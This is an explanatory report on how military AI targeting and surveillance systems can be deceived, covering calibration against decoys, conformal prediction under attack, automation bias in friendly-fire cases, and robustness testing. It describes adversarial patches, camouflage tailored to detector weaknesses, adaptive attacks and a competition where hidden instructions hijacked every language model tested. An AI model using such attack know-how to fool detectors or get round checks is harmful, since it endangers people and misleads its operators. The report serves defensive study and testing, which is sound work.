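The correction holds only while conditions stay similar to those in the calibration data. Suppose a detector labels both real howitzers and good dummies as howitzers, and the images used to calibrate it contain 19 real guns for every dummy. The label is right 95 per cent of the time on those images, so the detector is calibrated to report 95 per cent confidence. If an opponent sets out four dummies for every real gun, the label is right only 20 per cent of the time, but the detector still reports 95 per cent confidence.

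Calibration matters most when the software may decline to answer, which is called abstention. If a wrong identification carries a penalty of 10 and a second look a penalty of 1, the software should answer only when its chance of error is below 10 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence it answers, because that confidence implies an average penalty of only 0.5, but the true average among the dummies is 8.

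Software can also check whether an input is unfamiliar (out-of-distribution detection). A common method works like the training-data filters described earlier, flagging an image whose features lie too far from those of the training images. If the check flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar objects and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and one object in 100 is unfamiliar, only 16 per cent of the flags are correct, and operators may soon ignore them. The check can catch a new vehicle or a strange paint scheme. But like a residual test on a sensor, it misses a forgery that matches expectations, such as a dummy gun with the features of a real one.

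### Conformal prediction

A method called conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It needs labelled images that the model did not train on, for example 99 of them. For each image, the software calculates a score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct label

A high score means the model gave the correct label a low probability. For a 10 per cent error target, the software sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, the software reports every label for a new image that scores 0.70 or less, meaning every label the model gives a probability of at least 30 per cent. If the model gives "howitzer" 55 per cent, "truck" 35 and "tractor" 10, the software reports "howitzer or truck".

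The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all 100 images were equally likely to come in any order. The score of the new image's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, so the set contains the true label at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets. A drone could act on a set with one label and look again if there are two.

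Even without an opponent, the 90 per cent is an average. If a tenth of the vehicles are under netting, the sets might be right 94 per cent of the time in the open and only 50 per cent under the nets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the target for every kind of input without assumptions about the data. The true rate also depends on which 99 images are chosen for calibration, and typically varies by about 3 percentage points from one set to another.

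### When the opponent chooses the next image

An opponent breaks exchangeability by choosing the new case, perhaps after studying the detector. If camouflage lowers the model's probability for "howitzer" from 55 to 25 per cent, the correct label drops out of the prediction set. If every howitzer has that camouflage, the sets may almost never contain the correct label. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that even changes too small to see can drastically reduce coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label.

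Some versions of the method allow for conditions that change without an attack. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) lists versions for gradual drift, a new mix of inputs and a new mix of labels. But each needs information about the change. To allow for more dummies, the software needs an estimate of how common they are. To follow gradual drift, it needs feedback on which of its earlier answers were right, and a drone may never get confirmation of whether the howitzer it reported was wooden.

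Other versions assume a deliberate change of limited size. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, calculate how far any allowed change could move each label's score. They then either keep every label that might have passed the threshold before the change, or raise the threshold in advance. In their tests, coverage stayed above the target. This protection makes the sets larger, and a set that contains every label is useless. Jeary and colleagues note that an earlier method's guarantee was invalid and that the corrected version often produced such sets.

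Zargarbashi and colleagues instead add random noise to each image once and aim for higher coverage than they need. If the noise has a typical size of 0.5, they must aim for 96.3 per cent coverage on unaltered images to keep 90 per cent after a change of size 0.25. The threshold becomes the 97th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th. For changes larger than about 0.52, even the highest of the 99 scores is too low a threshold, so the set has to include every label. Using 9,999 calibration images raises this limit only to about 1.2, far below the change of about 43 made by the 50-by-50-pixel patch considered earlier.

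According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025), earlier methods of this kind needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The paper reduced the number to about 150. The later method needs only one, so it is faster, which is an advantage for a small drone. However, its guarantee fails if the opponent knows the noise in advance.

A designer could also calibrate on images that have already been attacked. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, show that coverage then stays close to the target, for example between 87 and 93 per cent, for a range of attack strengths. Calibrating against a stronger attack moves this range of strengths upwards but doesn't widen it, so the designer has to guess how strong the attack will be. If it is weaker than expected,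 the prediction sets are larger than necessary, and if it is stronger, they omit the correct answer too often.

None of these methods helps with a perfect dummy, because the opponent has not altered the image at all.

### Falling back

When a system detects that part of its picture may be wrong, it can drop a sensor, switch to a simpler mode or stop. Engineers call this graceful degradation. Suppose a drone's satellite position conflicts with the position from its camera, and the camera images match the map well. The drone can ignore the satellite receiver and navigate by camera. If cloud then hides the ground, only the motion sensors remain. With the same acceleration error as in the earlier example, their position estimate is off by 50 metres after 100 seconds. If the drone's reports have to be accurate to 50 metres, it should then stop sending coordinates, though it can still warn the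 convoy that there is a vehicle ahead.

A fallback must not depend on the part that failed. If a drone responds to false satellite signals by flying home on satellite navigation, the opponent may be able to steer it into their own territory. The opponent can also trigger a fallback on purpose. If every conflict between sensors sends the drone home, an opponent with a cheap transmitter can end every mission. A designer therefore has to choose a response that is tolerable even if the opponent triggers it every day.

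The crew also has to know that the system has degraded. In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. According to the Navy's investigation, described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system, which recognises friendly aircraft by a coded reply, was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

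A friendly jet that did not appear as friendly looked to the crew like one of the cruise missiles that Houthi forces had been firing at the ships. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the systems worked, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Even after someone radioed "stop shooting at us", a key watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. With a warning that the identification system was down, the crew would have known that the missing reply was not evidence that a jet was hostile, although the warning would not have identified the jets.

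### How people use automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. A person may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because no alarm has sounded. The opposite mistake, rejecting good automated advice, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on military identification, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, they usually received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Whether the advice was right or wrong was random.

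People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated probability of a change was 19 per cent among those least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 per cent among the moderately familiar, and was 22 per cent among the most familiar. Moderate familiarity may therefore produce more trust than either none or a lot. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the influence of the advice rather than the harm it does.

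*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, measured the harm more directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. The estimates are 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group when counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

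Military education may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this. The two groups took the test three years apart. The public also had more reason to take advice, because they were almost guessing on the practice aircraft. They got only 52 per cent right, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure looks too high as a measure of aversion. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so people would have had to refuse it nine times out of ten. The figure probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

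The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the study described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests resemble the mission, but it could be dangerous if an opponent has since found a weakness that the tests missed. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An opponent could exploit this by leaving a system undisturbed until the day of an attack, when its users trust it most.

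### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented military case of automation bias involves Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile homing in on its radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died. Two of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired on in that campaign were friendly aircraft.

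The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed very poorly and that batteries were often cut off from other sensors. The software worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 friendly flights and only nine missile engagements. A system that misclassified one friendly flight in 20,000 would still have made two such mistakes, and if it had fired both times, those would have been nearly a fifth of its engagements.

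In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Army psychologist John Hawley writes that operational tests had already shown that the system confused types of target, but that this information did not reach operators' training. Crews practised routines instead of judgement, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command nevertheless found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement.

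Rejecting a system's correct identification can be just as deadly. In 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, believed otherwise. People also misidentify aircraft from the cockpit. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported while the investigation was still under way that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was thought to be responsible.

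The published accounts of these cases show how crews fail when equipment breaks and time is short. They do not attribute the mistakes to enemy deception, but an opponent can try to create the same conditions.

### When is human review a real check?

Suppose 5 per cent of a system's target reports are false, and a reviewer with a separate thermal image catches four out of five of them. The false reports that get through are then 1 per cent of all reports. If the reviewer sees only the video that deceived the software, and the dummy in it is good enough to fool a person, all 5 per cent get through and the review adds no information. A reviewer who sees only the same video as the software can still help if the deception works only on software, as many adversarial patches do.

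A second reviewer does not help if both reviewers depend on the same data. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, before the F/A-18 was shot down in 2003, the Patriot battery reported the supposed missile to its headquarters, which also misjudged it. People had a better chance of judging correctly in the aircraft experiments, where they could check the advice on the easier aircraft by comparing the picture with a guide. On the harder aircraft, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left those trials out of their measure of automation bias because people had no way to verify the answer.

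Reviewers also need time and a practical way to reject an alert. If a system produces 240 alerts an hour, a single reviewer has 15 seconds for each. When nearly all of them are correct, reviewers start approving them out of habit. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, compares this to a medical machine that stopped so often for unimportant errors that its operators kept pressing a key to continue. In one case, pressing the key gave a patient repeated overdoses. Warnings can also be ignored, as apparently happened with the alerts about old records before the strike on the school at Minab.

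Training can help somewhat. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to have more control over the system and recommended, in a passage Hawley quotes, that they practise on confusing scenarios with surprises. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, concludes that organisations can use similar technology differently and that their rules and training can either build in automation bias or reduce it. But the *Gettysburg* is an Aegis ship, so a better approach does not rule out mistakes. Reviewers also need a source of information that the opponent has not reached, which training cannot supply.

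### When the link is gone

If jamming cuts the link to a system, nobody can review its decisions until the link returns. Some weapons already act without approval for each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists ship and air defences such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, along with Harpy-type drones that wait over an area for a target. The argument for letting weapons fire without approval is strongest in defence. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 67 seconds, so a ship that waits for a distant commander's approval may not fire in time.

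Daniels (2026) argues in *AI and autonomy in contested operations* that American forces should assume poor or no communications in most future operations. He writes that AI could keep track of targets after losing contact with its operator, but that rules on authority, testing and training have fallen behind. Several defence and AI companies supported the report, though its publisher, the Atlantic Council, says it kept control of the conclusions.

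*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, to extend mission command to machines. Armies already use mission command to cope with losing contact with people. A commander states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want to include machines because they think close human control assumes machines with little autonomy. But mission command relies on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem, and they answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet some of its principles. A lieutenant who finds children at a supposed command post can recognise that the order no longer makes sense, but a detector that has mistaken the building for a command post has no such reason to stop.

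The main objection is that the opponent decides when the link fails. An army that lets its drones attack alone whenever they lose contact gives the opponent a way to remove the human reviewer and then show the drone a decoy. Suppose a correct attack is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *w*. If the machine is right with probability *p*, attacking alone is worthwhile only if

*w* < *p*/(1 − *p*)

When a system identifies guns with 95 per cent accuracy, acting on its identifications is worthwhile on average if a mistake does no more than 19 times as much harm as a success does good. With four dummies for every real gun, accuracy falls to 20 per cent and that limit falls from 19 times to a quarter. The system still reports 95 per cent confidence, so it cannot detect that it should no longer have the authority to act.

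This favours delegating by type of action instead of granting general permission to act once the link fails. A drone without a link could continue to observe, avoid threats or fly home, because its operators can correct most mistakes later. Completing an attack on a target that a person has already chosen is riskier because nobody can call it off, but a new decoy is less likely to divert the drone. A drone is most exposed to deception when it chooses a new target alone. Permission to do so could cover only an area without civilians, and expire after a fixed time or when the position error grows too large. These limits would reduce the harm from a mistake, but an opponent could still make the drone waste its weapon on a dummy.

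### Who answers for a deceived attack?

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful in war, but a problem arises when the deception sends an attack towards civilians. Gary Corn, a law professor and former US military lawyer, discusses this problem in a *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. The problem is older than AI. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches.

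One possible test of responsibility is who controlled the weapon. Corn cites Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a non-treaty set of rules written by legal experts. Under this rule, a person who seizes control of a weapon system becomes responsible for its use, in proportion to the degree and duration of their control. If defenders take over an attacking drone and deliberately fly it into a school, they are responsible for that attack.

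Responsibility is harder to assign if the defenders only broadcast a false satellite signal and the drone hits a village 300 metres from its target, because they have influenced the weapon but not taken it over. The manual suggests that they may still bear some responsibility if the harm was foreseeable, as part of a general duty to take precautions. A defender who knows that the false signal will push drones towards the village is therefore more likely to bear responsibility than one who pushes them towards empty fields. If both sides are struggling for control when the drone crashes, it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

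In the third situation, the defenders only mislead the attackers' judgement, for example by putting a dummy howitzer beside an occupied farm. Corn thinks it is much harder to argue that this amounts to control. The attackers still chose to fire, and treating the deception as control could relieve them of their own duty to take precautions. However, the foreseeability argument also applies here, since anyone who puts a convincing target next to a family's house can expect an attack there.

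Corn leaves open what attackers must do to ensure their targeting systems and data are reliable when they know the enemy may deceive them. The friendly-fire investigations are only loosely comparable, because they concern military discipline rather than the law protecting civilians. Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case. The Navy blamed the *Gettysburg*'s captain despite the faulty equipment, because the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. If courts applied a similar standard to attacks on civilians, a record that the software had reported conflicting sensors before the strike would count against a commander who fired anyway, but a good enough deception would produce no such warning to record.

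## How is robustness tested, and how far can the results be trusted?

If a deception would trigger no warning during a mission, only testing can reveal the weakness beforehand. Testers can measure how often a system fails in conditions they have thought of, but it is much harder to predict how it will perform against an opponent who is looking for conditions the testers missed.

### What a test has to state

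A claim that a drone is "95 per cent robust" means little unless the testers say what the drone had to do, what the opponent could do, what the surroundings were like, what counted as a failure, and what the drone did when it could not finish the job.

For the drone at the compound, the task might be to tell the convoy within ten minutes whether the road is safe. The threat model might assume that the ambushers can silence their radios and jam the drone's link but cannot see its software. The conditions would include the light, the season and the strength of the jamming. A failure might be reporting the road clear when ambushers are present. If the drone cannot decide, its fallback might be to send the convoy by another road.

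A missing item can make a good result meaningless. For example, a drone that flies home at the first sign of trouble never reports a false "clear", so it looks perfect unless testers also count unfinished missions. Ukraine's drone test in September 2026 had a clear task and pass mark, but the published account doesn't mention jamming or decoys. WARBENCH specified how many facts it replaced but chose them at random, which a real opponent would not do. Testers can use NIST's classification of attacks as a checklist for the threat model.

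### What each kind of test can reveal

| Kind of test | What it is good at revealing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of corrupted data | Whether a new version does worse than the old one on known problems | Any attack that is not in the set |
| Simulation | Rare or dangerous situations, repeated thousands of times | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays and faults in the real computer and sensors | Real terrain, weather and crews |
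| Field trial with live jamming | Unexpected interactions between equipment, surroundings and people | Rare failures, because there are few flights |
| Red team | Weaknesses that nobody had listed | Weaknesses the team lacked the time, skill or access to find |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a drone's real flight computer and receivers to a simulator that feeds them artificial signals. Engineers may find that the computer is too slow, or that a receiver reacts to a false signal in a way its designers did not expect. The drone stays on the bench, so a mistake won't crash it.

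Test flights reveal other faults. Latent AI, which sells software for drones, describes one in which something went wrong in the control filter and the drone reacted as if it were falling. It shot up 200 feet (about 60 metres) and crashed. The company has an interest in selling its own test process, but the crash shows why a good score on recorded images is not enough.

Military exercises test systems against people who are trying to win. In November 2025, American soldiers used self-driving vehicles as part of the opposing force in a live exercise at the National Training Center, according to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. But soldiers in an exercise have little time to look for flaws in a vehicle's software because they have their own mission to complete. A red team, a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks, spends all its time looking for such flaws.

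### Attacks designed around the defence

The alarm described earlier, which rejects any position reading more than 15 metres from the prediction, would get a perfect score in a test consisting only of 100-metre jumps. That score would not measure how well the alarm performs against an opponent who keeps false readings within the 15-metre limit. A sound test therefore has to include adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence.

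Many defences against adversarial examples have passed their first tests and later failed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined 13 published defences. For each one, the researchers read the original paper, looked for possible weaknesses and built an attack around the most promising one. They circumvented the defences but did not conclude that the underlying techniques were worthless. They mainly criticised the original testing, which had made the defences look stronger than they were.

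The same problem later appeared in language models. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of Google's models, many academic tests of defences against hidden instructions use attacks that do not adapt, which makes them a useful baseline but overestimates security. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026) reported that defences that look robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimise against them. Its own attacks therefore targeted the exact quantity that each safeguard calculates.

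Repairing a known weakness does not prove that a system is robust. After repairs, the Go program KataGo beat every earlier adversary but lost to a new one.

Large competitions bring in more attackers with more ideas. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI (the part of NIST that evaluates AI models), describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading language models with hidden instructions. They hijacked every model at least once. Even a model that rarely fails could still be hijacked at least once in about 19,000 attempts, the average number per model. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

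The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked against the more robust models were especially likely to work against less robust ones too, but the reverse was not true. An opponent who cannot obtain an army's model might therefore practise on a more robust one that is publicly available. The competition involved text, so the pattern may differ for cameras or radar.

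A red team that finds nothing has shown only that an attack is difficult for people with its skills, time and access. Its report should state how many days it worked, how much computing power it used and what it knew about the system. Finding nothing in two days without access to the software is much weaker evidence of robustness than finding nothing in two months with a full copy.

### Three hundred trials without a failure

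Suppose a drone completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

With *p* at 1 per cent, this is 4.9 per cent. A drone with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore fail at least once in at least 95 per cent of such tests. Statisticians say that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering this limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

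The trials must also be independent. If the drone flies past the same dummy howitzer 300 times on one sunny afternoon, testers learn a lot about how it handles that dummy in that light, but very little about how it handles other targets or conditions.

Even a perfectly conducted test measures performance only under the mix of conditions that the testers chose. Suppose the drone fails whenever a vehicle is under one kind of netting and the sun is low, and this combination makes up 1 per cent of the test conditions. The 1 per cent failure rate is correct for that mix. But an opponent who discovers the combination can put that netting on every vehicle and move only at dawn, and the drone will fail every time.

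The opponent can use the same arithmetic to estimate how hard it is to find the weakness. If a captured drone fails in 1 per cent of conditions, 300 random trials have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. The opponent then needs to work out what caused it and whether it can be repeated. A failure caused by a type of netting is far more useful to the opponent than one caused by random sensor noise.

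Average accuracy can hide a weakness even when the tests include the condition that exposes it. If a detector is right 99 per cent of the time with nine kinds of camouflage and 9 per cent of the time with a tenth, its average across the ten is 90 per cent. Because an opponent will choose the tenth, testers should report the result for each condition, especially the worst.

Estimating a separate failure rate for each kind of camouflage takes many more trials than estimating one overall rate. If testers divide 300 trials equally among ten kinds, each kind gets 30, and 30 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate for that kind is below about 10 per cent. One solution is to search for bad conditions in simulation, which is cheaper than field testing, and then run most of the field trials under the worst conditions found. The failure rate in those trials will be higher than the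 average in ordinary use, but a better guide to what a determined opponent could achieve.

### From the simulator to the field

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, writes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario. It wants to use simulation more, but only if testers keep checking the simulator's predictions against physical tests.

These checks are necessary because running more simulated flights does not correct an error in the simulator. Suppose a drone fails in 10 of 10,000 simulated flights, a rate of 0.1 per cent. The simulator doesn't include wet lenses, which occur on 5 per cent of real flights and cause the drone to fail on half of them. The real failure rate is then at least 2.5 per cent. Another million simulated flights would not reveal the problem, but 50 real flights would have a 72 per cent chance of producing at least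 one wet-lens failure.

Some results described earlier, such as the ranking of roof patches and ground patterns for hiding cars, changed when researchers moved from computer tests to physical ones. Researchers have not yet physically tested the proposed defences for drone swarms.

Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same conditions in the simulator and in the field. If the simulator predicts that a detector will find 90 per cent of vehicles under netting and the field trial finds 60, they need to know why before relying on the simulator's other predictions. A simulator that matches field results in dry weather may still be wrong in snow.

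A field trial also only imitates war, since the testers operate the jammers and decoys themselves. DOT&E reports that the United States needs large, sustained investment in its test ranges to imitate threats that use AI and new methods of electronic warfare. Until the ranges can do this, a system may pass an otherwise realistic test against equipment the enemy no longer uses.

### What the official programmes have found

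DARPA's first large programme on this subject was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Its budget papers, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), described existing defences as brittle because of a focus on individual attacks and weak testing methods. GARD aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack and to test them in realistic scenarios.

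The most visible results of DARPA's GARD programme are public tools. The programme's page lists a platform for repeating tests of defences, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a set of images for studying how printed patches affect detectors in the real world. In March 2024, as the programme was ending, Matt Turek of DARPA said that it had built state-of-the-art defences and had given some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. Calling a defence "state of the art" compares it with other defences, and neither source gives a failure rate for a military system.

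A 2023 National Academies study of Air Force testing found that much of the research on attacks and defences assumed an attacker with free access to the model, which ordinary military security should prevent. It also found that benchmark datasets were inadequate for simulating attacks in operations, that defences trained on known attacks did not work against new ones, and that the effects of such attacks on people working with AI were poorly understood.

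The finding about access is only partly reassuring because, according to the same study, an attack developed on a more accessible model may also work on the real one, and an opponent can use camouflage without any access.

DARPA started a second programme, SABER, to find out what such attacks could do in the field. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), earlier experiments mostly took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. A real opponent would have less control, which makes attacks harder, but could also combine jamming, computer intrusion and physical decoys, which researchers have usually studied separately.

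SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a two-year programme to build a red team. The schedule is four months of planning, nine months of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles, another round against drones and a final stage to record the lessons. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants to test the surroundings, sensors, data links and training data as well as the model, because an opponent could interfere with any of them.

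DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that each exercise lasts at least seven days. The red team must deal with several sensors at once, and its attacks may include poisoned training data. It works with four levels of access to the system, starting with full knowledge of it, so the results should show how much an attacker gains from a stolen copy of the system. The programme also records how much computing power the attacks require.

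This is close to the test that research on failed defences calls for, but it covers small recognition models and excludes language models. The organisers expected to test vehicles that work independently, and possibly swarms as well. The red team learns from one assessment to the next, but the programme does not fund better defences, so it may reveal a weakness without showing whether a repair would last.

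The American software company Kitware is leading the development of physical attacks for SABER under a $4 million contract. The public documents contain no results. Much of SABER is secret, and its researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of attacks that work would help an opponent, but people outside the programme cannot tell whether the tests were demanding or whether anyone fixed the faults.

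### Test rules and faster procurement

In December 2024, the US Department of Defense issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* on operational tests of AI. These tests examine a complete system in realistic conditions and are run by organisations independent of its developer. The manual requires testers to keep a set of data that the developers never see, which must include unfamiliar examples and allow for false inputs. Testing must also cover data poisoning and attempts to evade the model, and extend to the system's other components and its users.

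The manual also requires the programme to monitor a system after it enters service and to set criteria for testing it again, for example after it gets a new sensor or the threat changes. Testers should support ways of returning the system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it starts to perform badly.

However, the manual excludes generative AI, such as language-model advisers, and reinforcement learning, such as programs that learn by playing against themselves, until test methods for them mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and its separate guide to autonomous systems (2025) give guidance for earlier tests, during development. DOT&E said in March 2026 that it would overhaul its test manuals to support faster procurement.

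The US military is under strong pressure to deploy AI quickly. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a January 2026 strategy memo makes the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release a main criterion for buying AI. The memo lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

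Slow testing also leaves units facing new camouflage with an older model while they wait. But DOT&E, the office that would catch a bad update, has shrunk. Hegseth ordered a reorganisation in May 2025 that cut nearly 100 of its civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

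Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route in February 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks whether explicit rules are needed to make sure someone oversees fast-track and classified programmes. The question matters more for classified systems because no outside researcher can check them.

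Frequent updates also create a statistical problem, because the result of 300 trials applies only to the version that flew. An update that improves recognition in snow may make it worse in sand. At 20 flights a day, repeating the trials would take 15 days, half of the 30 days the memo allows. A unit that retrains its model every day could never finish testing one version before the next replaced it.

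A practical compromise is to match the amount of retesting to the size of the change. Testers could run every update on the fixed set of corrupted data, which takes little time and shows whether the new version has lost an ability the old one had. A larger change, such as a new sensor or type of network, would also require field trials and another red-team test. Daniels recommends that red teams use battlefield conditions that were absent from the system's training. Until these tests are complete, the army could limit the new version to tasks where mistakes are easy to correct.

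### Scoring the whole mission

Accuracy does not measure how much a classifier's mistakes matter. At the fork in the road, the direct route was worth 10 if the compound was dormant and −40 if it was an ambush site, while the detour was worth 2. Suppose the two states of the compound are equally likely and the vehicle takes the direct route whenever its software reports "dormant".

| Software | Right at dormant sites | Right at ambush sites | Overall accuracy | Average mission result |
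|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3.5 |
| B | 62% | 98% | 80% | 4.1 |
| A, when ambushers deceive it | 90% | 80% | 85% | 1.4 |

Software B is less accurate than A but better for the mission, because it makes fewer of the mistakes that lead the vehicle into an ambush. Deception lowers A's accuracy by only five percentage points, but that is enough to make always taking the detour a better choice than following A.

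The right measure depends on the task. The National Academies suggest that a targeting system may need high precision, meaning that most of the objects it reports as targets really are targets. A surveillance system may need high recall, meaning that it finds most of the targets present. Decoys can lower precision and camouflage can lower recall, so a test that reports only one measure may miss the more serious problem.

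Testing also covers the people who use or supervise the system. The American manual requires testers to evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. SABER judges its red team by how much the team degrades both the vehicle and the human supervisor's decisions.

A mission score should also include the times a system falls back, because a drone that returns home after receiving false signals leaves the convoy without information about the road. But a single total can hide a disaster, since enough successful patrols would outweigh one attack on a school. Testers therefore need to report completed missions, false alarms, lost vehicles and harm to civilians separately, and let commanders decide which failures they can accept.
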